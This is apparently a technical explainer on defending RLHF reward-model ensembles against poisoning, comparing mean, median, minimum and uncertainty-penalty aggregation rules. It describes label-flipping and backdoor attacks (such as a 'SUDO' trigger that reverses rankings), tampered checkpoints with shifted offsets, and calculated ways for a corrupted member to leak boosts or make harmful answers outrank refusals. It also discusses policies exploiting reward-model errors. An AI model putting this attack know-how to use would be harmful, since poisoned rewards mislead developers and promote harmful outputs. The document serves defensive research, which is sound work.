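# Conservative reward aggregation and uncertainty penalties against poisoned reward models

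## Reward models, ensembles and the two places a corruption can sit

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human or AI judgements about which responses are better, then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among that model's outputs. Because any single reward model makes mistakes, some developers train several and combine their scores into one reward. Conservative reward aggregation does this cautiously, by taking the lowest score in the group or by subtracting a penalty from the average where the models disagree. A related method subtracts a penalty where a single model's estimate looks unreliable. Researchers designed these methods to handle ordinary errors, but the methods may also reduce the effect of deliberate tampering with a reward model or the data behind it.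 How much they reduce it depends largely on how many of the combined models are corrupted.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The usual training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. For language models, a labeller, who may be a person or another language model, compares two written responses to a prompt x and marks one as better. A preference dataset is a list of these comparisons.

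The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and three points about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the labellers' choices, but it does not check whether a label is honest. If someone swaps the two labels on a pair, that pair pushes the scores the wrong way, and the push is strongest when the model had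 ranked the two responses correctly by a wide margin.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. This is harmless with one reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that models trained separately may have different zero points, which makes the lowest or the middle of their scores meaningless. They add a small term to training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Christiano and colleagues normalise each model's scores before averaging them. Any comparison of scores across models relies on some step of this kind.

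The language model that learns from the scores is the policy. Developers train it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also restate the exact solution. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

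A corruption that adds δ to the score of one response multiplies the ideal policy's odds of producing that response, relative to any response with an unchanged score, by exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 1, the factor is about 22,000. If a method of combining scores halves δ, the factor falls to about 148, which is still a large distortion. These figures describe the ideal policy, which real training only approximates, so they don't predict the result of a given run.

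Best-of-n selection uses the reward model without further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The selected outputs stay fairly close to the original policy, since their KL divergence from it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. A corruption can promote only a response that appears among the n candidates. A response that the policy produces 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of appearing among 16.

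### Why developers began to combine reward models

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the law to reward models and calls it overoptimization when training keeps raising the learned score while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the term nearly the same way, as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one.

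Part of the cause is noise. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent error. Picking the highest-scoring response then partly selects for a large positive error. Gao and colleagues show that, when both parts are normally distributed, the real share of any gain in score equals the variance of true quality divided by the total variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. But such noise would only slow the improvement. For true quality to fall, the reward model must also make more harmful errors, such as giving high scores to odd text unlike anything in its training data, and a policy under training will drift towards the responses it overrates.

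Using several reward models is a partial remedy if their errors differ. An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores a developer combines. Each model in it is a member, and the aggregation rule is the function that turns the members' scores into one reward. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble in 2017, training each member on a random resample of the same comparisons and averaging the normalised scores, which had helped in early experiments. They also used disagreement between members to decide which clips to show to a human next. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) applied ensembles to fine-tuning language models, explicitly to reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues state the underlying assumption that different models err in different ways, so a bad response that one member overrates will usually get a lower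 score from the rest.

None of this work was designed with an attacker in mind. Christiano and colleagues allowed for bad labels by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of their training pairs in some experiments, to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. Neither kind of error depends on the content being labelled. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the setting as "semi-adversarial", but the opponent they have in mind is the policy, which finds and exploits existing errors. Any protection an ensemble gives against poison is therefore incidental, and depends on how closely the poison's effect on the scores being aggregated resembles an error made by a single member.

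### Poisoning and backdoors

Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the comparisons from which a reward model learns. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes two forms in earlier work, changing the labels on existing pairs and injecting new pairs. Label flipping is the more constrained of the two because, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes, the attacker has to work within a fixed dataset and cannot set rewards directly. Both forms differ from ordinary label noise because an attacker's changes all push in the same direction, while random mistakes about a topic partly cancel.

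A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a malicious annotator who writes prompts asking for harmful help, adds a secret word such as "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. The resulting reward model ranks replies normally unless the prompt contains the secret word, which reverses the ranking. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes how training on the backdoored reward model then embeds the trigger's effect in the language model itself. Developers who test the reward model on ordinary data will probably see nothing wrong, because that data does not contain the trigger.

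### Some members corrupted, or all of them

How well an aggregation rule can protect an ensemble of k reward models depends on whether the corruption is in some of the models or all of them.

In the first case, partial corruption, m of the k members are corrupted, with m < k. For example, a developer might download one member as a checkpoint (a saved file of model weights) and train the others in-house. If someone has tampered with the downloaded file, m = 1. Downloading reward models is common practice, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, chose reward models for close study partly by their download counts on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. A developer might also buy comparisons from three labelling vendors and train one member on each vendor's data, in which case one dishonest vendor corrupts one member. Similarly,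 each member might learn from a different AI judge, a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better. If an attacker compromises one judge, only the member trained on its judgements is corrupted. In all these situations the clean members still score the attacker's responses roughly correctly, and the aggregation rule can use those scores.

In the second case, the poison sits in something that every member depends on, most obviously the preference dataset. This form is shared-data poisoning. Coste and colleagues trained all members of each ensemble on identical data, varying only the random seed, because members trained on less data perform worse. Every member of such an ensemble sees the same poisoned pairs. Random resampling of the kind Christiano and colleagues used changes little. Each pair has about a 63% chance of entering a given member's sample, so if a hundred pairs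 are poisoned, each member trains on about 63 of them, and the poisoned share of its data stays the same on average. All members can therefore learn the poison, though perhaps to different degrees.

The base model is a second shared route, since every reward model fine-tuned from it can inherit a flaw or a planted behaviour. An AI labeller whose judgements feed every member's training set is a third. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how such dependence arises in practice. The team gathered public comparisons from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face, and in the large-scale stage language models and an earlier reward model did all the labelling and filtering. That pipeline produced eight reward models of different sizes. For the purpose of poisoning, an ensemble built from those eight would have something close to one source.

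The second case is easy to mistake for the first, because models that differ from one another can still share a base model or training data. According to *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), an earlier pair of Skywork reward models used different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, but learned from the same 80,000 preference pairs. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, directly or indirectly used the same base model or learned from highly similar data. That count measures shared origins, not poisoning, but it suggests that an ensemble assembled from the top of a public leaderboard would have far fewer independent sources than members.

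The developer's choices can also move an attack from one case to the other, even if the attacker does nothing different. For example, if the developer pools the three vendors' comparisons before training, every ensemble member learns from the dishonest vendor's bad comparisons.

Eisenstein and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with unintentional errors. In one example, a single member gives a good score to an off-topic reply, and the other members' scores can correct it. In the other, all the members give good scores to a long-winded reply that fails to answer the question, so a rule that uses only the scores cannot detect the problem.

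### Boosting and suppressing

A corruption can raise or lower scores. A boosting corruption raises the score of responses the attacker wants. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the poisoned pairs favour replies that mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, in a chosen tone. A reward model that learns this preference overrates praise for the drink, and the policy starts to praise it. A suppressing corruption lowers the score of responses the attacker wants to remove. For example, if a reward model marks down any reply that mentions a known side effect of a medicine, the policy stops mentioning the side effect, though nobody has taught it to say anything false. Label flipping can do either. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how a reward model trained on flipped pairs about one topic scores responses on that topic too high or too low.

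With a single reward model, a corruption that raises scores can have the same effect as one that lowers them. Only differences in score affect the ideal policy, so raising one response's score by δ is equivalent to lowering every alternative's score by δ. This equivalence no longer holds when a developer combines several models, because the aggregation rule may treat an unusually high score differently from an unusually low one.

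## Mean, median and minimum scores when some members are corrupted

Let r₁, …, r_k be the scores that the k members give to one response. The three simplest aggregation rules are:

- mean: (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k
- median: the middle score once all k are in order, or the average of the two middle scores if k is even
- minimum: the lowest of the k scores

Coste and colleagues use the term worst-case optimization (WCO) for training a policy on the minimum of the members' scores. When only some members are corrupted, the effect on the aggregate score depends on the aggregation rule, the number of corrupted members, and whether the corruption raises or lowers their scores.

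### Boosting a response

Suppose the clean members agree exactly and give a response the score s, while each of the m corrupted members gives it s + δ. The mean is then

((k − m)·s + m·(s + δ)) / k = s + mδ/k

so averaging shrinks the boost to m/k of its original size. The median stays at s while the corrupted members are a minority, because the middle place in the order still belongs to a clean score. Once they are a majority, it jumps by the full δ. The minimum stays at s as long as one clean member is left, so the boost has no effect until m = k.

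Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both mainly used ensembles of five. If one member of such an ensemble is corrupted with δ = 3, a response that every clean member scores at 1 gets a 4 from the corrupted member. The mean rises from 1 to 1.6, while the median and minimum stay at 1.

An attacker can make up for the mean's discount by choosing a larger δ. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), a paper on combining a robot controller's overlapping predictions, gives the general result that one corrupted input can move a mean by any amount, but a median stays within the range of the clean inputs as long as they are the majority. To raise the mean of five scores by 3 points, the corrupted member has to add 15. Someone who has edited a downloaded checkpoint can do that, but it is harder for someone who controls only the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 15 means that the lower-scored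 response would win about three comparisons in ten million, and training on a limited dataset will probably not push scores that far apart.

### What a gain of 0.6 does to the policy

A gain of 0.6, down from the original 3, can still change the policy substantially, because the ideal policy multiplies a response's odds by exp(gain/β). At β = 0.1, this gain raises the target's odds by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. If the target is otherwise as good as its alternatives and the starting model produces it 1% of the time, the ideal policy produces it about 80% of the time.

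That value of β is ordinary, since Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with values from 0.01 to 0.5. The same gain multiplies the odds by only 3.3 at β = 0.5, but by e⁶⁰ at β = 0.01, where the ideal policy would produce almost nothing but the target. Averaging therefore protects much better when the KL penalty is strong, though a strong penalty also limits what the policy can learn from uncorrupted scores.

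Whether a boosted target wins under the mean also depends on how the clean members score it. If they score the best alternative higher by a margin g, the target overtakes it only when mδ/k is larger than g. With one corrupted member in five, δ has to exceed 5g. In the running example with g = 1, the target gains 0.6 and still ends up 0.4 behind. Averaging is thus a reasonable defence against boosts to plainly bad responses, such as instructions for a crime, which the clean members score far below a refusal. It does much less against boosts to a response that the clean members score about as high as any other, such as a helpful answer that also praises a particular brand. The same margin matters in best-of-n selection, where a gain of 0.6 changes the output only if the target was less than 0.6 behind the winner.

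### Suppressing a response

If the corrupted member instead lowers its score by 3, the mean falls by 0.6 and the median does not change, which mirrors the results for the boost. The minimum falls by the full 3 points. The table shows the change in the combined score for each possible number of corrupted members in an ensemble of five.

| Corrupted members | Mean, boosted or suppressed | Median, boosted or suppressed | Minimum, boosted | Minimum, suppressed |
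|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.6 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | ±1.2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | ±1.8 | ±3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | ±2.4 | ±3 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | ±3 | ±3 | +3 | −3 |

Coste and colleagues recommend the minimum because it helps prevent overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. But the minimum also lets any single member lower the ensemble's score. If one vendor gives low ratings to any reply that mentions a medicine's side effect, the member trained on those ratings will score such replies low, and so will the ensemble, even though the other four members score them highly. Adding clean members does not prevent this suppression, and each new member is one more that an attacker could corrupt.

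A veto can also promote harmful responses. Suppose a prompt asks for dangerous help, and every clean member scores a refusal +1 and a harmful answer −1. The corrupted member lowers the refusal's score by 3, to −2, and leaves the harmful answer's score unchanged. The refusal then leads by 1.4 points under the mean, which gives it 0.4, and by 2 points under the median. Under the minimum, the refusal scores −2 and the harmful answer −1, so the harmful answer leads by a point although no member raised its score. At β = 0.1, the clean members' scores would multiply the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer by e²⁰, about 500 million. The corrupted minimum divides those odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

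Label flipping is likely to cause this kind of damage because it raises some scores and lowers others. If the topic-targeted attack in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* is aimed at dangerous requests, a member trained on the flipped pairs learns to score harmful answers higher and refusals lower. Suppose the four clean members give the refusal +1 and the harmful answer −1, and the corrupted member exactly inverts those scores. The minimum ignores the corrupted member's high score for the harmful answer but adopts its low score for the refusal, so both responses end up at −1. One member in five has then removed the ensemble's preference for refusing, and the policy's initial behaviour on such prompts stays as it was. If the inverted member also spreads its scores twice as widely, giving −2 and +2, the minimum favours the harmful answer. Under exact inversion, the mean still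 favours the refusal by 1.2 points and the median by 2.

### Conservative rules and robust rules

Eisenstein and colleagues write that an aggregation function should be conservative, meaning that it returns a lower score when the members disagree. They also describe the median as a robust estimate of the true reward. Robustness is a different property, meaning that a small group of members cannot move the result far in either direction.

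The minimum is conservative and resists boosts from a small group, but a single member can lower it without limit. The median is robust but not conservative. If three members score a response at 1 and two score it at −5, the median is 1, the same as if all five had scored it at 1. That is the right result if the two low scores are an attack, but it may be a bad mistake if they come from clean members that detected a problem the others missed, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer. The mean is neither robust nor conservative. Coste and colleagues say it is not conservative, since the policy can exploit a single member that overestimates a response. Subtracting a penalty for variance is another way to make a rule conservative.

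A developer could compromise between the minimum and the median by using, for example, the second-lowest score. Suppose the clean members agree and the rule returns the j-th lowest of k scores. Boosted scores move to the top of the order and suppressed scores to the bottom, so the rule still returns a clean score if at most k − j members are boosting and at most j − 1 are suppressing. These limits always add up to k − 1, so choosing a different rank only trades one kind of protection for the other. With five members, the minimum tolerates four boosters and no suppressors, the second-lowest score tolerates three and one, and the median tolerates two of each. The second-lowest score may suit a developer who worries mostly about boosting but does not want any one member to be able to force a low score on its own.

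A related problem arises when people misreport their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who each have a separate reward function, which the developer estimates from that labeller's comparisons. They show that one strategic labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximises average welfare. In their example, the labeller strongly disagrees with the others and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. They also find that a max-min method, which trains the policy for the worst-off labeller, gives labellers a reason to misreport.

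The replacement proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues estimates a range of plausible reward parameters for each labeller, takes medians across labellers for robustness, and then conservatively chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of those medians. Under certain assumptions about the available policies and how well each labeller's data covers them, a labeller can gain only a little by misreporting. They also prove that, without additional assumptions, any method under which truthful reporting is always the best strategy achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labellers. The result concerns labellers who want a policy that suits them better. A saboteur may not want that, so removing the incentive to lie would not necessarily stop one.

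### Offsets and scales

The calculations above assume that all members share the same zero point and scale. Training on comparisons does not ensure a shared zero point, because it leaves each member with an arbitrary offset that can differ from prompt to prompt.

This does not change how the mean ranks responses, because averaging adds the same total offset to every response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a constant leaves the ideal policy unchanged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, reach the same conclusion for best-of-n selection, finding that an offset changes how much the ensemble overstates a response's quality but not which response is selected.

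The minimum can break down completely when one member's offset is far below the others'. If that offset is −10 for a prompt, the member will usually give the lowest score to every response, so the minimum returns its scores and the other four members have no influence. If that member is the corrupted one, a boost of 3 passes through in full, and the minimum loses its main advantage. An attacker who supplies a tampered checkpoint can arrange this deliberately by subtracting 10 from every score. Testing the checkpoint's accuracy on preference pairs would not reveal the offset, since accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher.

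The median has a milder form of the problem. Suppose five members agree about quality but have offsets of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Without corruption, the median is the score from the member whose offset is 0. If that member boosts the target by 3, the target's scores in order are −4, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and the median rises from 0 to 2. Corrupting one member in five therefore raises the median by two thirds of the boost.

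With the term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to correct the offsets, the training loss for a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

They set η to 0.01, so a pair with scores of 7 and 5 incurs an extra loss of 0.01 × 12² = 1.44. Shifting both scores down by 6, to 1 and −1, removes that loss and leaves the gap at 2. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as toxicity scores, need no correction because the ratings determine the level of the models' scores.

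This remedy works only for members that the developer trains. For a downloaded member, the developer can instead generate several candidate responses to each prompt and subtract the member's average score across them. This cancels any constant that the attacker added for that prompt. However, if a corrupted member boosts one of 16 candidates by 3, its average rises by about 0.19, and subtracting that average lowers its scores for the other 15 by the same amount. Under the minimum, the target therefore gains 0.19 relative to those 15 responses, which multiplies its odds by about 6.5 at β = 0.1.

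Differences in scale mainly affect the mean. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem among human reviewers, some of whom give moderate judgements while others often use the extremes. For reward models, one cause is the reliability of the labels. If labellers choose the better response 75% of the time, the score gap that best fits their choices is 1.1 points; at 95%, it is 2.9. A member trained on more consistent labels therefore tends to have more influence on the mean. If one member's scores are spread ten times as widely as those of the other four, it carries 10/14, or about 71%, of the weight.

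Afrin and Shihab standardise each evaluator's scores before combining them, subtracting an average and dividing by a scale factor, using a separate calibration set. They note that this does not remove offsets specific to a prompt, so a developer who wants to use the median or minimum would also need to centre the scores for each prompt. Standardising is also weak against a backdoor, because a correction fitted on data without the trigger does not limit how far the scores jump when the trigger appears. Clipping every standardised score at −3 and +3 limits the jump, so that one member can move the mean of five members' scores by at most 1.2.

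Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues build such a limit into the rule itself. Their regularised median is the number z that minimises

z² / (2L) + |z − r₁| + |z − r₂| + … + |z − r_k|

Without the first term, the solution would be the ordinary median. With it, adding or removing one voter can shift the result by at most L, however extreme that voter's score is. They prove that neither the ordinary mean nor the ordinary median has such a limit. The limit has a drawback in small ensembles, because the result can never be further than k·L from zero. With five members and L = 0.2, every response that all members score above 1 gets exactly 1, so an excellent answer gets no more reward than a good one.

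### Ordinary spread among clean members

Clean members never agree exactly, so an attacker can still raise the median and the minimum somewhat. Suppose five clean members would score a response at 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. If an attacker corrupts the lowest-scoring member and adds 3 to its score, the median and the minimum each rise by 0.2, to 2.2 and 1.8. If the attacker corrupts the highest-scoring member instead, neither changes. The mean rises by 0.6 in both cases.

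Increasing δ does not help the attacker here, because the median and minimum can only move as far as the next clean score. With two of five members corrupted, the median stays within the range of the three clean scores, because at most two corrupted scores can lie above or below it. This guarantee is weaker when that range is wide, and a gain of only 0.2 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agree less about a policy's outputs as training proceeds, so the range probably widens during a run.

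*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound on the median's error. The paper is about distributed training, where a server combines updates from many machines and some of the machines may send false ones, but the bound also applies to single numbers. If f of n inputs are corrupted, the squared distance between the median and the honest average is at most a constant times (1 + f/(n − 2f))² times the variance of the honest inputs. The squared factor is about 1.8 when one input in five is corrupted and 9 when two in five are, so the bound becomes about five times looser while the corrupted inputs are still a minority. Once half or more of the machines are corrupt, no method can give a general guarantee of this kind. Data splitting aims to keep the number of affected members below that point.

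An attacker may do more damage by pushing the median in the same direction at every step than by moving it as far as possible each time. *Median Temporal Ensembling* compared these two attacks on robot tasks, and the consistent push did more harm in all four comparisons, significantly so in two. When the corrupted inputs moved the median as far as they could, the robot succeeded in at least 95% of trials on one task and 83% on the other. A poisoned reward model resembles the consistent attack because it favours the same kind of response throughout training.

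*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports how a median performs as the number of suppressors increases. Ten models estimated the probability that a case was positive, and the experimenters replaced some of them with adversaries that always reported a low probability. With no adversaries, the median missed 12.4% of positive cases. With one, two and three, it missed 15.2%, 19.4% and 27.6%. With five, exactly half, it missed 92.6%. A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, gave almost the same results. The increases with one to three adversaries come from spread among the honest models, and the jump at five is the collapse that the simple calculation predicts.

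The same experiment also tested weighting each model by its past accuracy on a calibration set. This missed fewer cases than the median at every number of adversaries, but still missed 64.6% with five. The calibration set is important to that result, because weights based on agreement between members can be less reliable. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) tested malicious evaluators that score language-model outputs, and weighted each evaluator by how close it stayed to the group's consensus. These weights often failed to separate malicious evaluators from honest ones, because malicious evaluators influence the consensus and can stay close to it. The median and trimmed mean tracked true quality better than a simple mean. Weighting by past accuracy can also fail when the corruption is a backdoor, because the corrupted member gets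 full weight on every input that lacks the trigger.

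## Penalties for disagreement between reward models

A developer can also make a rule conservative by starting from the mean and subtracting an amount that grows as the members disagree. Two versions are in use:

- uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): mean − λ · variance
- the standard-deviation rule: mean − λ · standard deviation

The variance is the average squared distance of the k scores from their mean, the standard deviation is its square root, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

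Coste and colleagues tested UWO as a defence against a single faulty member that gives high scores to bad responses. When the other members disagree with it, the variance rises, and the penalty cancels some or all of the extra reward. A boosting corruption in one member produces the same pattern of scores, so UWO looks like a suitable defence against it. Eisenstein and colleagues also penalised high variance, but subtracted one standard deviation (λ = 1). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, treats the same quantity as the lower end of a confidence interval for the true reward.

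The idea came from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. *UNIQ* (2026) describes MOPO, a 2020 method that trains several models of how an environment responds to actions and subtracts λ times the standard deviation of their predictions from the reward.

### How much of a boost passes through UWO

Suppose again that the clean members all score a response at s and the m corrupted members score it at s + δ. The mean is s + mδ/k. Each corrupted score lies (k − m)δ/k above the mean and each clean score mδ/k below it, which gives a variance of m(k − m)δ²/k². The change in the UWO score is therefore

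gain = (mδ/k) · [1 − λδ(k − m)/k]

The factor outside the brackets is the gain under the plain mean. The bracketed factor shrinks as δ grows and turns negative once δ exceeds k/(λ(k − m)). With one corrupted member in five and λ = 0.5, this threshold is 2.5. In the running example, with four scores of 1 and one of 4, the variance is 1.44, so the UWO score is 1.6 − 0.72 = 0.88, slightly lower than it would have been without the attack.

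Smaller boosts do get through. The gain is largest at δ = k/(2λ(k − m)), where it equals

m / (4λ(k − m))

With one corrupted member in five and λ = 0.5, the corruption can raise the combined reward by at most 0.125, which happens at δ = 1.25. With λ = 0.1, the maximum is 0.625, at δ = 6.25. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n selection and λ = 0.1 for reinforcement learning.

At β = 0.1, a gain of 0.125 multiplies the ideal policy's odds of producing the target by 3.5, and a gain of 0.625 multiplies them by about 520. A target that starts at 1% probability and is otherwise as good as its alternatives would rise to about 3% with the smaller gain and 84% with the larger. So with λ = 0.1, UWO gives little protection against a boost of well-chosen size unless the KL penalty is strong or the clean members score the target well below its best alternative. An alternative that leads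 the target by more than the leak limit stays ahead whatever δ the attacker chooses.

The most effective boost at λ = 0.5 is also easy to train into a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with a 1.25-point lead wins about 78% of comparisons, so an attacker who controls only the labels on one member's data could plausibly produce that lead. An attacker who edits a checkpoint would have to limit the boost to this size, because a larger one works less well.

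The limit rises quickly with the number of corrupted members. For five members and λ = 0.5, it is 0.33 when two are corrupted, 0.75 when three are, and 2 when four are. When all five are corrupted, there is no disagreement to penalise, so the full boost reaches the aggregate score.

### The standard-deviation rule as a majority test

The same scores have a standard deviation of δ√(m(k − m))/k, so under the standard-deviation rule

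gain = (δ/k) · [m − λ√(m(k − m))]

The size of the boost no longer affects whether the attack succeeds. The bracket is positive only if m/(k − m) is greater than λ². At λ = 1, the attack therefore succeeds only if the corrupted members outnumber the clean ones.

The table gives the change in the combined score for five members and δ = 3, with λ = 0.5 for UWO and λ = 1 for the standard-deviation rule.

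| Corrupted members | UWO, boosted | Standard deviation, boosted | UWO, suppressed | Standard deviation, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.12 | −0.60 | −1.32 | −1.80 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.27 | −2.28 | −2.67 |
| 3 | +0.72 | +0.33 | −2.88 | −3.27 |
| 4 | +1.68 | +1.20 | −3.12 | −3.60 |
| 5 | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 |

The median has the same threshold as the standard-deviation rule, but once three members are corrupted, it raises the score by the full 3 points, compared with 0.33 for the standard-deviation rule. The standard-deviation rule's gain is still proportional to the boost δ, so if three members boost a response by 15 points, its score rises by 1.65. UWO at λ = 0.5 lowers the score by 18 points, because it penalizes variance, which grows with the square of the boost.

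Other values of λ move the threshold. With five members, λ = 0.5 is just enough to cancel a boost from one member, and λ = 2 is enough to cancel a boost from four. By Samuelson's inequality, the rule at λ = 2 never returns more than the lowest of the five scores, so it is at least as pessimistic as taking the minimum.

*RewardUQ* divides by k − 1 instead of k when computing the standard deviation, which makes it about 12% larger for five members. At λ = 1, corrupted members must still be a majority to raise the combined reward, but the gain from three of them falls from 0.33 to 0.16.

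### Spread and offsets weaken these limits

When the clean members don't agree exactly, an attacker who controls a low-scoring member can raise the mean and reduce the disagreement at the same time. In the earlier example, the five honest scores run from 1.6 to 2.4 in steps of 0.2. If the attacker controls the lowest-scoring member and raises its score by 1.75, the UWO score at λ = 0.5 rises by 0.245, about twice the leak limit for members that agree. An attacker who controls the highest-scoring member can raise the UWO score by at most 0.045.

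The majority test also becomes approximate, and is reliable only for boosts that are large compared with the ordinary spread in scores. For example, under the standard-deviation rule at λ = 1, raising the lowest of those five scores by about 0.8 increases the penalized score by 0.21, even though only one member is corrupted.

Offsets do more damage. If a tampered checkpoint subtracts 10 from every score for a prompt, UWO at λ = 0.5 gives s − 10 to an ordinary response that the clean members score at s, because the mean falls by 2 and the penalty subtracts another 8. If the checkpoint also boosts one target by 3, scoring it only 7 below the other members, the target gets s − 5.32. The target gains 4.68 on its competitors, more than the boost itself, because the boost brings the corrupted member closer to the rest and reduces the penalty. Under the standard-deviation rule, the target gains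 1.8 in the same situation. Centring downloaded members' scores for each prompt is therefore as necessary for these penalties as for the minimum.

### Suppression

When a corrupted member lowers its score for a response, the mean falls and the disagreement rises, so the penalty lowers the aggregate score further. If one member scores the response 3 below the others, the aggregate falls by 0.6 under the mean, 1.32 under UWO at λ = 0.5 and 1.8 under the standard-deviation rule at λ = 1. At β = 0.1, these drops divide the response's odds by about 400, 540,000 and 66 million, respectively.

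A penalty can do worse than the minimum, which passes the full 3 points. It does no worse in this example when there is one suppressor, but with three or four members suppressed, the standard-deviation rule returns less than the lowest score, as the table shows. UWO returns less than the lowest score even with a single suppressor if that member lowers its score by more than k/λ, which is 10 points here.

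Both penalties also let an attacker lower a response's aggregate score by raising the score that one member gives it. Suppose four clean members score a refusal at +1 and a harmful answer at −1, while a corrupted fifth member also gives the harmful answer −1 but gives the refusal 8. The refusal's scores have a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 7.84, so UWO at λ = 0.5 gives it −1.52. The harmful answer ranks higher, at −1, because the members agree on it and it receives no penalty. An accuracy test on preference pairs would not catch the corrupted member, because it correctly ranks the refusal above the harmful answer. Under the mean, the median or the minimum, raising one member's score cannot lower the aggregate. Clipping the members' scores makes the attack harder by limiting how far apart they can be.

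Flipped labels are less of a problem for these rules than for the minimum. If the corrupted member exactly inverts the clean scores, giving the refusal −1 and the harmful answer +1, it differs from the others by 2 points on both responses. The two penalties are equal and cancel in the comparison, so the refusal stays ahead by 1.2 points, as it does under the mean. A penalty changes the ranking only when members disagree more about one response than about another.

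### Choosing λ

The variance penalty depends on the units of the scores. If every member's scores double, the mean and the standard deviation double but the variance quadruples, so UWO needs half the λ to keep the same balance. *UNIQ* notes that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, which suggests that a λ tuned on one set of reward models may not suit another.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value instead of tuning one. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain and imagine an opponent who may shift the distribution of possible rewards downwards, paying a cost for each shift. The coefficient on that cost could differ from the KL coefficient β used in training the policy, but they set the two equal for simplicity. For an ensemble, the resulting reward is

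−β · log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_k/β)) / k]

This expression approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, it reduces to UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

Putting that λ into the leak limit gives a maximum gain of βm/(2(k − m)). The ideal policy divides gains by β, so a boost can multiply the target's odds by at most exp(m/(2(k − m))), whatever β is. If the clean members agree, this limit is 1.13 for one corrupted member in five and 7.4 for four in five. At β = 0.1, the formula gives λ = 5, which provides much stronger protection than the λ of 0.1 or 0.5.

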